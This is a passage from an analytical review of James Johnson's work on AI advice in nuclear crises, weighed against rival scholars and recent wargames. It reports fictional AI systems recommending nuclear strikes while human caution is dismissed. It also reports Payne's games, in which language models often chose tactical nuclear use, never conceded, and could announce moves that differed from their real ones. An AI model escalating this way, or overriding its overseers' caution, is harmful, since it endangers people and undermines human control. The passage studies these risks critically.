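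Johnson distinguishes prediction, which fills in missing information from patterns in data, from judgement. A program might estimate how likely an enemy is to retaliate, but it cannot settle which national interests are worth soldiers' lives. He also argues that machines cope badly with new situations because they extend patterns from the past, while people can infer the best explanation for something they have never seen. He was writing about narrow, task-specific systems. This second argument has weakened because current models can reason through unfamiliar problems, but his argument about judgement does not depend on how capable the machine is.

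His case against speed has held up better. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents. Faults in a complex system combine in ways nobody foresaw, and in a tightly coupled system each step sets off the next before anyone can intervene. Johnson fears that automating the loop would give military command both properties. Boyd himself thought that higher levels of command should keep a slower rhythm than the units below them. Yet Johnson finds that a Pentagon report on joint command and an article in the Chinese military newspaper *PLA Daily* both promote automation without addressing its strategic consequences.

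He also worries about "mission command", in which senior officers set the aim and leave their juniors to choose the means. Live data from the battlefield may tempt generals to make those choices themselves. Junior officers would then get little practice at making decisions, and would have to manage alone if the enemy jammed the network.

### The AI commander

Johnson's book *The AI Commander* (2024) is about "centaur" teams of humans and machines. Paul Scharre, who writes on autonomous weapons, coined the term "centaur warfighting" for teams in which a human directs machines that are stronger and react faster. His example is an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and shells. The gun could fire unaided, but a human authorises each target to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

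Johnson doubts that the human would really stay in charge. In *The Challenges of AI Command and Control*, an essay for the European Leadership Network, he argues that if armed forces automate the decision loop, AI will become a "de facto strategic actor", possibly without anyone intending it. He imagines a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2027 in which a swarm of Chinese drones, out of contact with its controllers, attacks an American aircraft carrier. An American bomber then strikes the base that houses China's missile submarines, and China eventually detonates a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii.

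No human approves the drones' attack in this story, so it illustrates outright delegation and does little to show how advice turns into command. Humans also make the worst decisions in it. The Pentagon authorises a strike on a nuclear submarine base, and China responds with a nuclear explosion.

The essay is better on the moral and psychological dilemmas. If engineers programmed ethics into weapons, as some hope to, somebody would still have to choose which ethics, and officers could use the program to shed responsibility for killing. But Johnson rejects the simple argument that machines should stay out of war because they have no feelings. He writes that drone pilots often form deep emotional bonds with their targets and that many suffer long-term mental health problems, although many people expected drones to make killing feel like a video game.

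Another danger is anthropomorphism, or treating machines as persons. An officer who thinks of a program as a wise colleague may stop checking its work. Chatbots make this more likely, because they imitate human conversation and tend to agree with the user. Johnson's own term "AI commander" adds to the problem, because it suggests someone who could take the blame.

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, predict that machines will direct people. The minotaur of Greek myth has a bull's head on a man's body, and in their comparison the machine is the head and the person is the body. AI is already better at planning and sorting information than robots are at crossing mud or loading a weapon, so an army may find it easier to replace the officer than the soldier. In Amazon's warehouses, software decides where to store goods and tells workers what to fetch and where to find it.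 The workers could not find the goods without it. Sparrow and Henschke think commanders will often have a moral duty to hand over control, because faster machines could prevent friendly fire and keep soldiers alive.

This is a serious challenge to Johnson because it combines much of his account of where armies are heading with the conclusion that the result need not be worse. It is most persuasive for tasks such as identifying enemy tanks, where armies can measure how well a machine performs. They have no comparable record of how machines perform in nuclear crises.

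Johnson returns to responsibility in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (2026). In a conference paper with the same main title, he writes that researchers have examined advisory systems far less than autonomous weapons. He proposes that designers combine three ethical traditions, which stress good character, rules and consequences. He also adapts exemplarism, which uses admirable people as models of right conduct. Officers would always be able to override the software. But the traditions can conflict, for instance when breaking a rule seems likely to save lives. Designers who settle such conflicts in advance make part of the officer's moral decision.

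### Synthetic foresight

Johnson develops his argument most fully in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026), which deals with generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and simulations. "Synthetic foresight" is his name for AI-generated simulations of an enemy's intentions and of how a crisis may unfold. He thinks it blurs the line between forecasting, which estimates how likely an event is, and foresight, which imagines a range of possible futures so that a surprise does less harm. In his view, an imagined future looks like a prediction when it comes with a percentage and a vivid animation.

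He describes three ways this could destabilise a crisis. One is that repetition makes unlikely disasters seem normal. If a model keeps showing China using nuclear weapons in response to American naval activity near Taiwan, planners may start to prepare for it as a matter of course. Human analysts have often avoided predicting rare disasters because they would probably be wrong and look foolish, but a program has no reputation to protect and can generate such scenarios continuously.

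Johnson also worries that AI could create false certainty about an enemy's intentions. When Iran retaliated against an American base in Qatar in 2025, it took care to avoid casualties, and human analysts recognised the restraint. Johnson suggests that an AI system might have labelled the attack simply as aggression. He does not report testing one, and a model trained on histories of past crises might well have detected the restraint too.

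The last is a feedback loop, in which one side takes precautions because of a simulation and the other side's software classifies them as preparation for an attack. Johnson illustrates it with a fictional crisis over Taiwan in 2028. An American system called Starfire gives an 82 per cent probability that China will fire missiles at Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. An intelligence officer objects that the Chinese may only be holding an exercise or sending a warning. The admiral replies that if the system is right and the Americans do nothing, they will have to explain to Congress how they lost Guam.

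American forces go on alert and disperse aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. China's system then puts the chance of an American strike within 48 hours at 91 per cent and recommends preparing to attack American nuclear forces. When China mobilises its missile brigades, Starfire treats this as confirmation and raises its estimate to 95 per cent. Officers who still urge caution are dismissed as "human noise".

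When Starfire raised its estimate from 82 to 95 per cent, the odds went from about 4.6 to 1 up to 19 to 1. That increase would be justified only if China was about four times likelier to mobilise when planning a strike than when not. But American forces had just gone on alert, so China would probably have mobilised even if it had no plan to attack. The mobilisation was therefore very weak evidence of a planned strike. The danger of war may have grown, but only because the American alert had frightened China.

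The scenario explains the mechanism well but is not evidence that events would go this way. Johnson wrote his scenarios with the help of ChatGPT and other language models, partly to expose the models' tendency to produce neat stories of escalation. It is also unclear how much the AI matters, because an admiral who dreads explaining the loss of Guam might act the same way on a human analyst's estimate of 82 per cent.

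Johnson does not claim the outcome is inevitable. He reports that analytic tools helped clarify activity at Pakistani bases during a recent crisis with India, making it less likely that anyone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations. He also acknowledges Holmes and Wheeler's opposing view that AI could help leaders understand an enemy and find ways to de-escalate.

### Changing how leaders use the advice

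The same AI advice may affect two leaders differently. In *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026), Johnson borrows the psychologist Philip Tetlock's distinction between "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds when the evidence changes. Tetlock studied expert predictions and found that those of foxes were more accurate. Johnson argues that the two types will differ in when they trust, question or override a machine, and that a leader's way of thinking matters as much as the system's design. This complicates deterrence, because a government trying to send a signal would need to know both the software's likely advice and how the rival leader treats it.

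His remedies in the article on synthetic foresight are therefore mostly aimed at the user. He doubts that better data or software that explains itself would be enough, because an advanced system may be too complex for anyone to follow its reasoning during a crisis. He recommends "cognitive forcing", techniques from medicine and aviation that make people think more slowly. Doctors pause to check a diagnosis before acting on it, and pilots use a checklist before take-off. In Starfire's case, a checklist might have required the admiral to ask whether China was reacting to his own alert.

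A pause is practical when the warning covers 96 hours, but much less so for the NORAD operators with three minutes. Johnson is also inconsistent about delay. His checklists are meant to produce careful examination. But he cites a 2024 war game about Taiwan in which leaders put off decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations, and he treats their hesitation as a danger because commanders need speed.

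The training he recommends for officers would also cover automation bias. In one experiment cited in his 2020 article on delegation, people who had been taught about this bias made fewer errors of certain kinds. But a little knowledge may be risky, because other studies suggest that people with almost no experience of AI distrust it, while those with moderate experience often rely on it too much.

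Finally, Johnson proposes war games that pit different combinations of humans and AI against each other, to see how machine-made scenarios change what players believe and whether the safeguards work. Such games could also help show how much the AI matters in his Taiwan story. Some players could see Starfire's animations while others got the same 82 per cent estimate in a typed note from an analyst.

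## Where scholars disagree with Johnson, and what war games show

No two nuclear powers have fought a war using AI, and no leader is known to have had a language model's advice during a nuclear crisis, so Johnson and other scholars have to argue from theory, fiction and war games. They disagree about whether nuclear weapons keep small wars from growing, what a fictional crisis can prove, and whether AI advice would inflame or calm a real one.

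### Does a nuclear stalemate keep small wars small?

Two countries that can each destroy the other have good reason to avoid all-out war. In the 1960s the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that this stalemate also makes smaller wars more likely, because each side expects the other to stop before all-out war. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. A government might seize a disputed island, assuming that nobody would risk nuclear war to take it back.

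They disagree about how safe the assumption is. On the "red-line" reading, fear of nuclear war limits the fighting, so a small war has a negligible chance of becoming an all-out nuclear war. On the "brinkmanship" reading, that limit is unreliable. A government cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war that would destroy its own country, but it can take steps that might let events get out of control, and hope that its rival gives way first. Thomas Schelling, who applied game theory to nuclear strategy, called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". It works only if the danger is real, so every small war between nuclear powers carries some risk of nuclear use.

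History supports the red-line reading. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. When India and Pakistan fought in Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, the war stayed conventional. But a modest risk and some luck could have produced the same record. If each crisis had a 2 per cent chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance of getting through twenty crises without it would still be about two in three.

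In *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, Johnson (2024) sides with the brinkmanship reading. He thinks the red-line reading dominates among scholars and policymakers and makes them overconfident. In his view, AI weakens the ceiling by leaving leaders less time to step back, adding to the confusion of battle, and creating new kinds of accidents when people and machines fight as a team.

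He also does not expect better warning software to help much. He borrows Robert Jervis's analogy that better brakes would not make a game of chicken safer, because the drivers would go faster to frighten each other as much as before. This is true of leaders who want to frighten their rivals, but a leader who wants to back out of a confrontation would welcome better warning software.

Johnson illustrates his argument with two fictional wars over Taiwan, both set in 2030. In the first, the "flash war", a Taiwanese coast guard boat sinks a Chinese drone vessel at 6.30 one morning. Disinformation and cyberattacks follow, and China's mobile nuclear launchers start to move. An American decision-support system recommends a show of force, so the White House sends an autonomous bomber over the Taiwan Strait. China's system warns that the Americans may be about to attack and advises a limited conventional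 strike on targets such as Guam. Chinese leaders approve it. At 7.55 the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike. Millions die, and afterwards nobody can fully explain why the systems gave that advice.

The second war is a new version of the invasion story, set in 2027, from his essay on AI command. It again ends with a Chinese nuclear explosion off Hawaii. Chinese leaders intend the explosion as a limited warning, but neither government can convince the other that it is trying to hold back. This story fits the brinkmanship reading well, because China deliberately takes a nuclear risk to make the Americans back down.

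The flash war is a poorer test of the red-line reading, which assumes that both sides trust their ability to retaliate. The Chinese leaders in the story have already stopped believing in the stalemate, and they attack because they fear that an American strike is about to disarm them. A defender of the red-line reading could accept every step of the story and reply that the ceiling lasted as long as the stalemate did. Johnson's better argument is that AI may cause leaders to doubt the stalemate. The dispute then returns to whether software can find hidden missiles, or whether leaders believe it can.

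### What can fiction prove?

Johnson has told the flash war story at least three times. It opens *AI and the Bomb*, and *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (Johnson 2022) had already given the full timetable, with the war set in 2025. The 2024 version moves the war to 2030 but keeps the same two AI systems and the same minute-by-minute events. It also repeats a mistake in the dates. The leaders authorise the nuclear exchange on 12 December, but the events leading up to it take place on 14 June.

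He says he uses such stories to illustrate and test assumptions, not to make predictions. This is reasonable, because there has been no nuclear war since 1945, which leaves little data for statistical analysis, and methods that rely on past wars may miss what is new. Anyone writing a story has to spell out who does what and when. Johnson also lists his assumptions before each of the 2030 wars, so readers can change one and ask how the outcome would differ. He hopes that officials who have thought through such stories will be harder to surprise.

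The obvious objection to Johnson's scenarios is that he chooses how they end. In the flash war, neither leader telephones the other, and no adviser questions the software before the missiles launch. Johnson's own criteria for a good scenario include exploring ways to de-escalate the crisis, yet both of his 2030 wars end in a nuclear explosion.

Johnson acknowledges part of the problem in the 2024 article, where he admits that fiction of this kind uses hypotheses that nobody can falsify and that it can seem contrived. Yet in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, Johnson (2023) had conceded that his arguments were mostly deductive and recommended "falsifiable" scenarios to make up for the lack of evidence. The flash war scenario is not falsifiable. It makes no predictions, so he could move it by five years without changing any of its steps.

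Adding detail to a story can also make it more convincing but less probable. The flash war scenario requires at least seven events in sequence, from the first American show of force to the president's approval of a nuclear strike. If each had an even chance of following from the one before, the full sequence would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. Johnson could fairly answer that many other sequences of events lead to the same disaster, but his central claim is about likelihood, and a story can show only that such a sequence is possible.

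Johnson notes that American think tanks used *Ghost Fleet*, a novel about a future war with China, to argue for speeding up Obama's pivot to Asia, which Johnson criticised in his first book. He says his own fictional scenarios have no such agenda and are less centred on the United States.

The reviewer for Arms Control Today called *AI and the Bomb* the most important book in recent years about preventing nuclear war, and found the flash war "gripping". The reviewer praised Johnson's imagination and command of deterrence theory and found almost no fault with the book, but treated his remedies as a first attempt.

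The reviewer also mentions, without complaint, that Johnson uses "AI" as shorthand for a group of technologies that includes cyberspace, space technology, GPS and 3D printing. This is a weakness, because if a hacked satellite and a faulty prediction program both count as AI, readers cannot tell how much of the danger would remain without AI.

### Does AI advice inflame a crisis or calm it?

Few people in this debate want software to launch nuclear weapons, and some think the fear of it is overblown. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders will not give up that much power. In China, for example, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch. Johnson could accept this and still worry about the advice the chairman receives.

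The main disagreement is over using AI for advice. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions but wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how crises might escalate. This use is close to the synthetic foresight that alarms Johnson.

Holmes and Wheeler argued in a 2024 article, summarised in Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, that AI could be a calming influence. In a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, a frightened leader may see everything the enemy does as pure aggression. Software that feels no fear could suggest several motives for the same move, including the enemy's own fear. Holmes and Wheeler want the software to complement human judgement and remain under human oversight.

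In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) replies that the stabilising uses of AI depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals rarely have. This is a serious problem for joint projects such as checking treaty compliance. It matters less for a president asking AI for other explanations of an enemy's behaviour, because the president could do that without the enemy's help.

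Zatsepina also points out that governments understand deterrence differently, which is harder to answer. Russian thinking relies more on coercion and deliberate ambiguity than Western thinking does. Software built on one country's assumptions could therefore misread another country's signals even when it works as designed. The president would then receive a mistaken account of what Russia wanted.

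Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks pessimists and optimists may each be right at different times. People tend to trust a new technology more than they should, and automation bias is most dangerous then. After accidents and disappointments, they may trust it too little. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading ones were available. An officer with the same attitude might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. As people gain experience, their trust should come to match what the technology can do.

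Horowitz also doubts that most armed forces will be reckless in the meantime, because they want systems that work and leaders want to keep their options open. Like Johnson, he expects governments that doubt their second-strike capability to take more risks with AI, and he suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan might be tempted.

Experience may not help as much as Horowitz hopes, because nobody gets regular practice at nuclear crises. Software also changes quickly, so officers who have learned one system's faults may soon have to learn another's. If Johnson is right that AI makes governments doubt their second-strike capability, AI would help create the condition that Horowitz considers most dangerous. Horowitz says it is too early to make even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability.

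### What the games found

The most detailed recent experiment comes from King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced a move of its own, and then chose its actual move, which could differ from the announcement. Both players moved at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

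Both sides used nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats, in 95 per cent of the games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind intended for the battlefield, in 95 per cent as well. The rates for each model were lower:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it reached full-scale nuclear war |
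|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Models reached full-scale war three times, but only once by deliberate choice, when Gemini chose it. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised that action to the top of the scale.

Eight of the options were concessions or forms of surrender, and no model ever chose one. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

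The results support Johnson's fear that a machine might treat nuclear use as one more option. They also give some support to Holmes and Wheeler. In one game Claude identified the possibility that each side was mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. But in another it identified a dangerous spiral and ordered a large nuclear campaign anyway, so a model's ability to identify escalation may not stop it from recommending more.

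The rules help explain why the models were so aggressive. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Some scenarios also included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again. The models may simply have been playing to win. Even so, in one game two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

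Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and newer models have since replaced the ones he tested. The games also had no human players, and the models made the decisions themselves. This is a larger limitation when applying the results to Johnson's argument, because he worries about a person who acts on a machine's advice.

Other games have included people. Payne cites earlier research in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a December 2024 game at George Mason University that compared a human and an AI version of the National Security Council, which advises the American president, in a crisis over Taiwan. The AI council produced long lists of recommendations that covered nearly every angle, including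 evacuation, humanitarian aid and public communications. The human council concentrated on the issues it thought most pressing and made major decisions about those. Comparing the two councils cannot show whether such a list would help a president catch something the advisers had missed or just take time to read.

Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, came closer to Johnson's question. At the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, they asked a group to work through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan with a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest military action and explain the likely consequences. The assistant slowed the players down. They immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did, and they wanted to compare its advice with that of the human experts around the table.

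Johnson cites this exercise as a case of leaders delaying their decisions, but the players were invited specialists in technology and the region, and the assistant was imaginary. Such people may be unusually inclined to question a machine, and they risked nothing by taking their time. The exercise shows that a group can resist AI advice, but it is weak evidence that a president with minutes to decide would do so.

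Chivvis and Kavanagh say the delay could leave the United States a step behind its enemy, but could also give advisers time to challenge a shared assumption. They also warn that a group too confident in the system might simply defer to it. One expert compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there.

They also cite an experiment by Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg on how people react to an enemy's mistakes. Participants were more willing to retaliate when an enemy's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. This supports Johnson's argument that AI could make accidents more dangerous, although leaders with real forces at risk might be more cautious than the participants were.

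In *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas (2024) asked people from government, the armed forces, industry and universities to decide how best to use a new AI tool as a crisis over Taiwan grew worse. The game ran at Stanford's Hoover Institution from August 2023 to November 2024. A game like this can show when people use the tool and when they ignore it. To find out whether the tool makes war more likely, researchers would also need similar groups to face the same crisis without it.
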